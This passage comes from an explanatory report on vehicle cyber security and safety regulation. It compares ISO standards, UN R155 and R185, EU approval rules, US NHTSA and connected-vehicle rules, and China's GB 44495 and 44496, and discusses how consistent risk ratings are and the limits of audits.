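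One team need not do both the safety and the security analysis. Some researchers have built security into existing safety analysis. Lautenbach and colleagues, whose risk method influenced ISO/SAE 21434, preferred a separate security analysis that follows the same phases as ISO 26262, because safety and security require different expertise. Separate analyses are probably better for a large company, provided the teams meet. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) traces the need to align safety and security standards back to the beginnings of vehicle security research.

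Three newer documents help with automated vehicles. One is UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, first published in 2020. It lists many things a safety case should address, including maintenance, misuse and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate, and it leaves the details of security engineering largely to other standards. If a car brakes for no apparent reason, the lists would help most with identifying causes that no single team had thought of.

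ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing a complete automated driving system (ADS), which helps engineers connect results about individual parts to the behaviour of the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers functions based on artificial intelligence, where the mistake may lie in the training data rather than the code. Engineers following it would ask, for example, why the camera software was trained on so few images of steel gantries in low sun. None of the three documents gives a method for converting the feasibility of an attack into a failure rate, so people still have to judge whether the combined case is good enough.

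### Measures that work against each other

A protection against attack can make an ordinary failure worse. Suppose the brake ECU receives an emergency braking request with an invalid authentication code. The request may come from an intruder, or from a genuine camera ECU because a workshop forgot to install its new key. Rejecting the request blocks an intruder, but if the camera ECU is genuine, it disables emergency braking when the car needs it.

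In a car with hydraulic brakes, it is probably right to reject an emergency braking request that fails the authentication check. The driver can still brake with the pedal, and if the car tests the key at every start, it can warn the driver of a problem well before an emergency. A driverless car has no driver to fall back on. If it stops whenever too many messages fail the check, an intruder can stop it by sending invalid messages. If it carries on, it may be driving without emergency braking.

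Safety measures can help an attacker. Cars often respond to a suspected fault by switching off the affected function, so someone who can imitate the fault can switch the function off without forging a valid command. For each automatic shutdown, the safety case should explain who could trigger it deliberately and what the car can still do afterwards.

The teams also disagree about how quickly to fix flaws. Safety engineers want long tests before anyone changes brake software, because a rushed fix may introduce a worse fault, while security engineers want to close a publicly known flaw within days. The company can partly resolve this in advance by agreeing on a shorter set of tests for small, isolated changes and by designing the software so that most fixes are small and isolated.

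Access for repairs causes a similar conflict. Mechanics and investigators need to read data from an ECU, but other people can use any connection left open for them. Breier and Hou suggest permanently disabling connections that nobody needs after production and requiring authentication for the rest. This preserves repair only if independent workshops can get the authorisation.

### Are the ratings just opinions?

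Critics object that feasibility points are guesses that look like measurements, and that a team under cost pressure can guess low. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) reported that they had trouble rating feasibility realistically and consistently in their first months of using ISO/SAE 21434 at a supplier. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner's team singled out the opportunity for access as a factor that analysts understand very differently.

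In the invented braking case, the total after publication was 18, which is medium. Raising any one of the five factors by a single level would make the rating low or very low, so a team that wanted a lower rating would need to justify only one such change.

The standard's weights are only examples, and Lautenbach notes that it leaves the method almost entirely to whoever applies it. *PSP Framework* (2023) nevertheless treats the weights as fixed, and complains that they can produce misleading results because users cannot adapt them to vehicles. Companies that copy the example table get its odd jumps, such as from 4 points at one month to 17 at six months. If they write their own tables instead, their results may not be comparable.

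There is little direct evidence on how well assessors agree about attacks on cars. Breier and Hou did not measure whether different analysts would reach the same ratings with their method. Two studies of other kinds of software give a rough idea. In one of them, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls on a four-level scale. They agreed exactly in 60% of cases and to within one level in 96.7%. The second figure is high partly because the scale is short, since two people choosing levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

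*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system, reported a better result. After two practice examples, eight participants rated threats by answering a detailed set of questions, and a formula turned their answers into severity bands. The bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that narrow questions and some practice make ratings much more consistent, but it does not show that the original rater was right.

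Like security ratings, safety ratings vary between raters, although critics of security ratings seldom mention this. Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 practitioners, most of them functional safety specialists, to rate unintended braking by a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The practitioners worked in three groups, whose first-round ratings ranged from quality management, which involves no ISO 26262 requirements, to ASIL B.

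The researchers then gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability, but the three groups still disagreed in the next round. After some members changed groups, all three arrived at ASIL A, though one had rated the severity of possible injuries higher than the other two. The groups never agreed on an ASIL for a second hazard, in which the pod hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

Safety and security analyses both involve subjective judgment, so subjectivity is no reason to trust the first and dismiss the second. But a safety rating leads to a hardware target that engineers can check against data on failed parts, while data on attacks are much scarcer. *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry* (Oka and Vadamalu, 2026) discusses a scoring system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. The score can help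 a manufacturer decide which fixes to send out first. It is less useful for brakes, because there is no confirmed public case of a malicious attack on them to learn from. A 30-day forecast is also little help in judging the risk to a car that will be on the road for 15 years.

Defenders of the ratings reply that a manufacturer has to decide what to protect anyway, and that a written rating at least lets others challenge its reasons. That is a fair defence if someone does. A second team could rate the most serious threats independently, and both teams could check whether changing one factor by one level changes the decision. For a hazard that can kill, the manufacturer could act on the highest attack feasibility rating that either team can justify, and require test results from anyone who wants a lower one.

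## What must a manufacturer prove under UN rules, before and after sale?

Under UN rules, a manufacturer must convince an approval authority that it manages the risk of attack competently and that each vehicle design reflects this. It does not have to show that attacks succeed less often than a set rate. UN R155 sets these duties for both ordinary and automated vehicles. A newer regulation, UN R185, adds duties for automated driving systems (ADS), mostly about how safely the car drives.

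### A certificate for the company

R155 covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one ECU. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it finds, treats and monitors risks. It can then apply for approval of a vehicle type.

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check the manufacturer at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate lapses or is withdrawn, the authority reviews the vehicle approvals that depend on it and may withdraw them too.

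The management system must cover development, production and the period after production, which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. For a popular car, that could easily mean 20 years of watching for new flaws. When a flaw needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", but R155 sets no specific time limit. The authority and the manufacturer have to keep their approval documents for only ten years after production ends, so the documents may be gone while some of the cars are still in use.

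The duty also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN working party on automated vehicles in May 2026 what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer shuts down and cannot meet its obligations after sale. If a bankrupt company's signing key is lost, nobody might be able to fix a known flaw in its cars.

### The threats that every assessment must consider

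For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the critical parts, how they interact, and the outside systems they connect to. The usual method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), but R155 doesn't require a particular method. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know.

An annex lists nearly 70 examples of threats, from dishonest staff with access to the manufacturer's servers to a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. It also gives countermeasures. Three of the entries bear directly on brakes and locks:

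| Threat | Countermeasure in the annex |
| --- | --- |
| False settings for key functions, such as brake data or the threshold for firing an airbag | Control access to the vehicle's data and software |
| Manipulation of functions that work at a distance, such as remote keys and immobilisers | Apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| Malicious messages on an internal network such as CAN | Consider measures to detect them |

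The wording on internal messages is the weakest of the three. A vehicle "shall" verify that messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment are authentic, but measures to detect malicious messages on its own network only "should be considered". The thieves who got into a Toyota's network through the headlight wiring used false internal messages.

R155 partly makes up for this elsewhere by requiring manufacturers to use another countermeasure if a listed one is not sufficient for a risk they have identified. A manufacturer must therefore do more than consider detection if it rates theft through the wiring as a high risk, but probably not if it rates the risk as low.

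The annex hardly deals with posters or projected lane lines that deceive a camera. Its nearest entry is interference with sensors, for which the countermeasure is again security controls for systems with remote access, and these do nothing against a poster. The assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", so an authority could insist that it include such deception. But R155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a poster is not a cyber threat.

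The requirements are looser for older designs. If a car's first approval dates from before 1 July 2024 and the manufacturer could not have developed it under a certified management system, the manufacturer may instead show that it considered security adequately at the time. It may also replace a listed countermeasure that is not technically feasible. Both allowances carry over when the authority extends the approval, so a model line could keep them for years. For motorcycles, the cut-off date is 1 July 2029.

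### How much does the authority check?

The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, first checks documents that show how the manufacturer manages suppliers, what the risk assessment found, which protections are in the design, and how the vehicle detects and logs attacks. It must then test a vehicle to verify that the documented protections are present. It may run these tests with the manufacturer, and they cover only a sample, chosen mainly from the risks that the assessment rated as high.

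A sample can miss a lot. Suppose a car has 100 protections, five of which don't work, and the authority tests ten at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is:

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 42%

Concentrating tests on high risks makes the authority more likely to find serious weaknesses if the risk ratings are sound. But the manufacturer rates the risks, so if it has underrated a threat, the authority is also less likely to test the protection against it.

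The authority must refuse approval in any of these cases:

- The risk assessment is incomplete.
- The manufacturer has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified.
- The vehicle has a dedicated space for other companies' software, and the manufacturer has not secured it.
- The manufacturer did not test its protections well enough before approval.
- The manufacturer has given the authority too little information to judge.

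R155 sets goals without measurable thresholds. It requires protections to be "proportionate" and testing to be "appropriate and sufficient", but does not specify a minimum length for authentication codes or the share of intrusions a detector must catch. Manufacturers can therefore adopt better methods without waiting for a new regulation, but two competent authorities can examine the same car and disagree about whether it passes.

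The drafters evidently expected such disagreements. Before granting its first R155 approval, an authority must tell the others the minimum performance levels it has adopted for each requirement and how it checks them. The others have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot agree, the UN working party has to settle on a common interpretation. These disagreements matter because countries that apply R155 recognise each other's approvals. A manufacturer may be able to choose where it seeks approval, so the least demanding authority can affect which cars are on the road in all of those countries.

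There are no public figures on how much the authorities differ. In 2026 they were still discussing one case where differences matter, when a manufacturer gets its company certificate from one authority and its vehicle approval from another. The second authority may never have seen how the company works. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) summarises two proposals. One, from May, would require an authority to refuse approval unless it had issued the certificate itself. The other, made in June by the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, would require manufacturers to provide additional information for approvals involving more than one authority. The May proposal is stricter and would stop a company from choosing one authority for a lenient audit and another for a lenient vehicle test.

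After approval, the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring found, including new attacks, and confirm that the protections still work. The authority must verify this information and can require a remedy. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. R155 does not require anyone to publish the reports, so owners and outside researchers normally learn nothing from them.

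### Has R155 made a difference?

The most visible effect of R155 is on which cars manufacturers sell. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) cites the 2022 amendment to the general vehicle safety regulation that brought R155 into EU law. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its electronics did not meet the requirements, but continued to sell it elsewhere. It also withdrew most versions of the petrol 718 Boxster and Cayman from the EU. Volkswagen gave the cost of new electronics as a reason for ending production of its small Up.

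These withdrawals are good evidence that manufacturers took the deadline seriously, but weaker evidence that cars became harder to attack. The withdrawn models were old designs, and their makers judged that new electronics would not pay for themselves before production ended. Cars already on the road kept their existing electronics.

No authority seems to have announced that it refused or withdrew an R155 approval. Perhaps manufacturers comply, authorities are lenient, or manufacturers correct problems or drop an application before a formal refusal. Authorities must notify each other of refusals and withdrawals, but not the public, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

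Independent researchers can test approved cars, though with difficulty. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), a case study of Tesla, matches each weakness it found in the mobile link to a requirement in R155 or in R156, which covers software updates. An attacker would have to be close to the car. R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks, and a car with some remaining weaknesses can comply, so the findings do not establish that Tesla broke the rules. According to the study, many vehicles give researchers little or no control over the mobile connection, so they cannot examine much of what happens on it.

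### The new rules for automated driving

The UN vehicle forum adopted R185 and a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), on 24 June 2026. The two share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that R185 binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals, while GTR 26 is a template that each country may turn into national rules.

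R185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and take effect the same day, at the end of January 2027. That date agrees with The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the start within roughly a month of the June vote, which was too early. Individual countries can still decide not to apply the regulation.

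Vehicle approval also does not give a company permission to run a driverless taxi service. In Britain, for example, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds authorisation, licensing and rules for vehicles in use (Gardner, 2026, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*).

The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS, much as R155 requires one for security. It must also submit a safety case for the claim that the ADS creates no unreasonable risk. The authority reviews the safety case and audits how the manufacturer chose the situations it analysed.

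The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, because each has gaps that the others can fill. For example, to test how a vehicle responds when another car cuts in sharply from the next lane, engineers can simulate thousands of combinations of speed and distance, repeat a few dozen on a track with a soft dummy car, and search the road data for variants they had not thought of. If the real vehicle brakes later on the track than in the simulation, they have to correct the simulation before they rely on its other results. R185 therefore requires simulations and other test environments to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News.

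### Who is a competent and careful driver?

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, nevertheless calls the demands on driving skill modest.

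How modest they are depends on how the manufacturer defines this driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the standard as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, and no approach is preferred. For instance, they could compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver or a description of good driving behaviour.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the reference driver brakes at 7 m/s². The distance needed to stop is:

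speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With a reaction time of one second, the reference driver needs about 27.7 metres to stop and does so in time, so the ADS must too. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver needs about 34.6 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, so an ADS that did the same would meet the benchmark. The authority therefore has to examine the assumed reaction time as closely as it examines the ADS.

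Like the EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles, the benchmark does not indicate how well an ADS should resist an intruder.

A safeguard against ordinary misuse may make an attack worse. Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active, which stops a passenger from turning the wheel by accident. Unless the manufacturer provides another way to stop the vehicle, this also removes the override that a driver of an ordinary car could use if an intruder got into the steering.

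### Which cyber security problems must a manufacturer report?

R185 covers security mostly in general terms. According to Inside Global Tech, automated driving systems must have cyber security and software update capabilities. R155 contains the detailed duties. In countries that apply both regulations, a new automated vehicle needs approval under each.

The UN group on cyber security is still working out how security provisions and the ADS rules fit together. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's agenda for April 2026 included a review of the security and software requirements in the ADS rules, only two months before the forum adopted those rules. The group's mandate, which runs to November 2029, includes reviewing how security provisions apply to GTR 26.

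The two sets of duties meet most directly in reporting. Under R185 the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authority. A proposal from 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would change the draft guidance on which security problems belong in those reports:

| Draft wording | Proposed change |
| --- | --- |
| "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" | "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" |
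| "ADS control channel manipulated" | Deleted |
| A reference to the R155 management procedure | Reporting must align with R155 where that regulation applies |

The first change would make the duty to report begin earlier. Under the draft wording, a manufacturer reports after someone has broken into a brake computer. The proposed wording would also require it to report a flaw that a researcher had found but nobody had exploited. This is an improvement because the same flaw may be in every car of the model.

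R155's definition of "threat" makes reporting difficult because it covers any potential cause of an unwanted incident. A large manufacturer probably identifies potential causes every week. If it reported them all, the authority would struggle to find the urgent ones, but if each manufacturer chose which to report, the reports would not be comparable. A reporting threshold would help, such as a workable attack on vehicles already in use.

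The deletion could leave a gap. Suppose an intruder takes over a staff account at a robotaxi company and sends a car false directions. The message comes from the genuine workstation in the correct form, and no ECU in the car has been altered. The deleted phrase, "ADS control channel manipulated", describes this attack well. The new wording covers it only if a false instruction counts as a threat to an ECU. The UK has been trying to extend R155 to cover compromised operators, so it would be odd for the ADS guidance to stop mentioning this route of attack.

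Aligning with R155 avoids making manufacturers report the same event twice in different ways. But R155 requires only one report a year, or more "if relevant", which is slow for a driverless fleet whose software changes every few weeks. The guidance is also unfinished. The UN working party sent it to the forum for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

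### Repairs to a regulation that has not started

R185 already has a list of proposed corrections. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some of R185's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A manufacturer may therefore have a duty that no authority knows how to check. A new UN workshop, where countries can compare how they apply the rules, first met on 15 October.

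According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and that audits of safety management become more uniform. The recovery plan matters more for security. TARA has no impact rating for an attack on thousands of cars, but the plan would at least require the manufacturer to decide beforehand how to stop the cars, tell the passengers and confirm that the cars are safe to restart.

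The UK and its approval agency have also considered separate approval for an ADS that a supplier sells to several carmakers, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. The drawbacks they list include requirements that are hard to divide between the two companies, information that one may withhold from the other, and unclear legal responsibility. Security would be particularly hard to divide because the supplier can protect its own computer but does not control the gateway the carmaker connects it to.

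In its proposal on end-to-end driving systems, Japan acknowledges that they respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive detailed maps, but it is concerned that they are hard to investigate after a crash. It proposes first identifying the main issues, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then drafting amendments. There is no draft requirement yet, so a manufacturer that seeks approval for such a system in 2027 will probably have to make its case under the general rules.

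The Netherlands proposed an AI management system in October 2026. It would regulate AI through a company's procedures for handling training data, developing and checking models, controlling changes and monitoring vehicles in use. It would operate alongside the management systems for safety, security and software updates. One stated advantage is that it avoids product-specific AI test procedures and a new approval for each model update.

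That would suit companies that retrain their models often. But retraining can improve a model's driving in heavy rain while making it worse at recognising an unusual lorry, and an audit of the procedure would not reveal that unless the company's own tests did. A reasonable compromise would be to approve routine updates based on the company's procedures, and require new evidence from the car when an update affects when or how hard it brakes.

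### The EU's own approval rules

The EU introduced its own rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022, without waiting for the UN. The European Commission amended them in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The original version covered three uses: vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated valet parking.

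A UK government summary of the 2022 version lists much the same elements as R185, including in-service reports and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management. The EU version also sets performance requirements for different traffic scenarios and a minimum set of test scenarios for every applicant.

Germany's approval authority, the KBA, explains in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* that the 2022 rules let it approve such vehicles in small series. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its safety management system. Limiting the number of vehicles is a crude but useful defence against attack because it caps how many cars a single flaw can affect.

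Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU rules do not resolve the risks of automated driving before approval. The rules limit where the cars may drive, test the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and move much of the remaining checking onto public roads after sale. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. That description seems fair, but whether it is a reason to reject the rules depends on the alternative. No laboratory can reproduce all the traffic a car will meet, and people who share the road with human drivers also bear risks they did not agree to. Eriksson's objection is strongest where the public cannot see the results, as with the unpublished annual reports under R155.

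### Can an audit find an unsafe car?

Critics of R155 and R185 object that an authority can approve a well-organised company and still miss a dangerous product. An auditor may find a complete risk assessment, trained staff and minutes of every meeting, even though the car's gateway passes braking requests from the infotainment system. R155 addresses this with sample tests but sets no minimum number. R185 sets no single performance figure that an ADS must reach, as Sidley noted of the draft GTR.

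Defenders reply that fixed tests go out of date. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out that software updates change how a system behaves in ways that periodic certification cannot track. Attack methods change too. Tests written in 2015 might have concentrated on the mobile link that Miller and Valasek used in the Jeep and missed the theft through the headlight wiring seven years later.

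Manufacturers can also design for a known test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during that test, a fraud exposed in 2015. A published security test would also help attackers somewhat, since they could concentrate on whatever it left out.

The argument from updates is weaker than it first appears, because an update makes both a test before sale and an earlier audit out of date. An authority could repeat an automated set of tests whenever the brake or driving software changes, probably at less cost than another audit. It could also keep part of the set secret and revise it every year.

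Some tests would stay relevant for years. A car should not brake because the infotainment system sent a request, install software without a valid signature, or start while its key is 50 metres away. These requirements will make as much sense in 2040 as they do now, although the ways of violating them will change. China's planned national standard for automated driving moves toward such tests by adding uniform test scenarios to the mix of test methods in GTR 26, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site.

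A short list of compulsory tests would catch careless manufacturers, but audits and monitoring would still be needed for attacks that nobody foresaw when the list was written. The main risk of combining them is that companies start to treat the list as all they have to do. R155 would help here because it already requires manufacturers to protect the vehicle against every risk they have identified, whether or not the authority intends to test for it.

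## How do the United States and China handle the same risks?

The United States mostly checks cars after they go on sale, while China tests them beforehand against fixed requirements. Neither country applies UN R155. The US has also begun to exclude some suppliers because of their country of origin.

### What an American manufacturer certifies

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve designs, but it later buys some cars and tests them. Self-certification keeps responsibility with the company, which can't defend a bad design by pointing to a government certificate.

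However, the manufacturer's declaration covers only the federal safety standards, none of which deals with cyber security. The brake standard tests how well a car stops, not whether the brake ECU checks who sent a command. NHTSA's cyber security guidance, last revised in 2022, recommends separating internal networks and authenticating safety-critical messages, but it is voluntary.

The United States has some checks before sale. California requires makers of driverless cars to certify that the cars can detect and respond to cyber attacks. Vehicles that don't meet a federal standard, for example because they have no pedals, need an exemption from NHTSA. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now attaches operating conditions to these exemptions and can change them as the automated driving system (ADS) develops. The agency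 could presumably use these conditions to demand evidence about security.

### When is a security flaw a defect?

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and must then notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the company can contest in court. A car can meet every standard and still have a defect. NHTSA said in 2016 that a security vulnerability may count as a defect even if nobody has exploited it. The 2015 Jeep recall had already followed a demonstration of a vulnerability rather than a criminal attack.

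The limits of this power are less clear. In 2023 NHTSA declined to seek a recall over the missing immobilisers in Hyundai and Kia cars, partly because the danger came from criminals who broke open the steering column. A manufacturer could make the same argument about brakes, since anyone who attacks them is also a criminal. The argument would probably fail if a stranger could brake a moving car from outside, because that would directly endanger the occupants.

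### What crash reports can reveal

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system or Level 2 (supervised) driver assistance. Before that, it learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that volunteered the information.

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. These numbers don't show which type of system is safer, because the distances driven differ and companies must report minor crashes for an ADS but not for a Level 2 system. The reports have still been useful. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's contact with the companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

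NHTSA has asked for approval to continue the reporting for three more years, with lighter requirements, and is drafting a permanent rule. But the order, like the UN definition of a safety-critical occurrence, applies only when there is a crash, so companies don't have to report an intrusion that doesn't cause one.

### The global rule in Washington

In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* asked for public comment on the draft of GTR 26, the UN's template for national rules on automated driving systems. NHTSA asked whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with American standards, how they would affect innovation, and what data supported or contradicted them.

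In one response, SAFE (2026), an American energy and transport security group, supported international harmonisation but warned that standardised data access and reporting after sale could help foreign governments force disclosure, spy on people or copy technology. It therefore asked for a "minimal viable dataset". The concern is reasonable for a company that has to report to several governments, but too small a dataset could leave out the network records investigators need to distinguish an attack from a fault.

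The US voted for the rule in June. The vote did not change American law, because a country only has to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can explain in writing if it decides it can't.

A safety case requirement would be awkward to adopt in the United States because American safety standards must be objective, with tests that let a manufacturer establish for itself whether its vehicle complies. With a safety case, somebody must judge whether an argument is good enough, which fits type approval much better than self-certification. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on its own ADS performance requirements. A three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an industry standards group, supports this work, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

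NHTSA is replacing its voluntary ADS guidance from 2017. It opened the process on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish draft chapters one at a time, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Comments are due to close on 31 July 2027. The 2017 guidance had a section on cyber security. GlobalAutoRegs lists the 15 possible chapters that NHTSA presented to the UN group in October. They include remote assistance, safety cases and work zones, but none is named cyber security. NHTSA may intend to cover it within other chapters or leave it to the separate 2022 guidance. Neither would be ideal, because that guidance addresses vehicles in general, and a driverless fleet also depends on remote staff and their workstations.

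### A rule about who supplied the software

The strictest American rule on vehicle security is the connected-vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it leaves out full-size city buses like the Chinese one tested in Norway.

| What the rule bans | Starting date |
| --- | --- |
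| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
| Cars with connectivity or ADS software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction | Model year 2027 |
| Imports of connectivity hardware from such companies | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

The software restrictions took effect on 17 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). At least 60 days before first selling or importing each model year, a manufacturer must declare that it has investigated its suppliers and found no prohibited software.

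The rule focuses on the car's external connections and on automated driving. It does not cover the built-in software of an ordinary brake ECU, so a Chinese company can still supply that software. This priority is defensible because a supplier needs some connection to misuse a car remotely, but the rule does not address flaws in the ECU itself.

Software is exempt if its developers finished it before 17 March 2026. Under the eCFR, the official online collection of federal regulations, it loses the exemption if a company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. The aim is to stop such companies from secretly adding something new. But if only the original Chinese developer understands the code, a security fix from that developer would make the software prohibited. The manufacturer then has to replace the software, find someone else to repair it or ask for permission.

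BIS can grant that permission, called a specific authorization. Applicants must describe the software, propose ways to reduce the risk, and provide supporting documents such as a threat assessment. BIS aims to decide within 90 days. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford applied to continue importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus. BIS also has general authorizations for limited uses, such as cars on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year. It amended these in June and added a registry of approved suppliers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*.

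Congress may go further. In early December 2026, four lawmakers from both parties and both chambers agreed on the text of a Connected Vehicle Security Act, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the bill would keep Chinese cars out until at least 2042 and could restrict foreign ownership of brands. Neither chamber had passed it as of 4 December, but the House planned to vote the following week under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

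Li (2026) reported in July, in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, that Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, wanted the bill substantially narrowed. Its scope is hard to set partly because Chinese investors own stakes in carmakers from other countries. Two of them together hold almost a fifth of Mercedes-Benz, so a low enough limit on Chinese ownership would exclude a German company.

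### Should trust depend on origin or on tests?

The case for judging suppliers by origin is that a supplier can change its software after it has been tested. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to send a harmful update, and the company may be unable to refuse or to tell anyone. If a supplier has permanent access to hundreds of thousands of cars, it therefore makes sense to ask who could put pressure on it.

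Those who prefer testing reply that a supplier's country of origin is not a measure of its software's quality. The researchers who interfered with a Chevrolet, a Jeep, a Tesla and a Nissan exploited ordinary mistakes that a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have prevented. A supplier from a trusted country can still be hacked or employ a dishonest engineer. A ban based on origin also treats careful and careless Chinese companies alike.

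The bill's sponsors defend it on both economic and security grounds. Senator Elissa Slotkin, quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026), called it an issue of "both economic and national security" and said that millions of jobs were at stake. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but the risk to jobs does not show that a particular car is dangerous.

Restrictions based on a supplier's origin mainly address deliberate misuse by whoever keeps access to the vehicle, while testing mainly addresses flaws that anyone could exploit. A ban based on origin therefore can't replace testing, which is itself a poor substitute for limiting a supplier's access. The specific authorization uses some of both approaches, because it starts from origin but lets a manufacturer make its case with evidence. If a bus operator, for example, required a second signature on updates,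 it would have less need to trust any single supplier.

### China's fixed requirements

China has two mandatory standards for these risks. GB 44495-2024 covers vehicle cyber security and GB 44496-2024 covers software updates. Both have applied since 1 January 2026 to new models that seek approval, and will apply to previously approved models from 1 January 2028. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) grants approval based on test reports from designated laboratories.

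Like R155, GB 44495 requires a management system and a risk assessment. It also sets technical requirements for every car and describes how to test them. Laboratories check, for instance, that the car rejects altered remote commands, blocks requests between its internal networks unless they are explicitly permitted, and prevents unauthorised changes to stored brake data.

Another test checks a car's external connections for known flaws. They must not contain a serious vulnerability that a recognised automotive database published more than six months earlier and the manufacturer has not dealt with. This modest requirement doesn't cover unpublished flaws, but it is useful because teams in the Chinese hacking contests found flaws that had been published long before.

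GB 44496 resembles UN R156 but requires the manufacturer to get the user's confirmation before an over-the-air update. The car must also let occupants unlock the doors from inside during installation. In 2019, an update left people stuck in an electric car from the Chinese maker NIO on one of Beijing's main avenues for about an hour.

China's newest standard covers driver assistance. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that MIIT released it on 2 July 2026 and that it applies to newly approved models from January 2027. Cars with these systems must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management.

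American lawmakers see such connections as a threat, and more than 100 members of Congress wrote to President Trump in May warning about the data connected cars collect. Both positions have some logic, since a regulator needs data from many cars to learn how driver assistance fails, but a remote link brings the same risk of mass interference that worried Norway's bus operator. The GB 44495 test for altered commands protects the link against outsiders, but not against a manufacturer acting on a government's orders.

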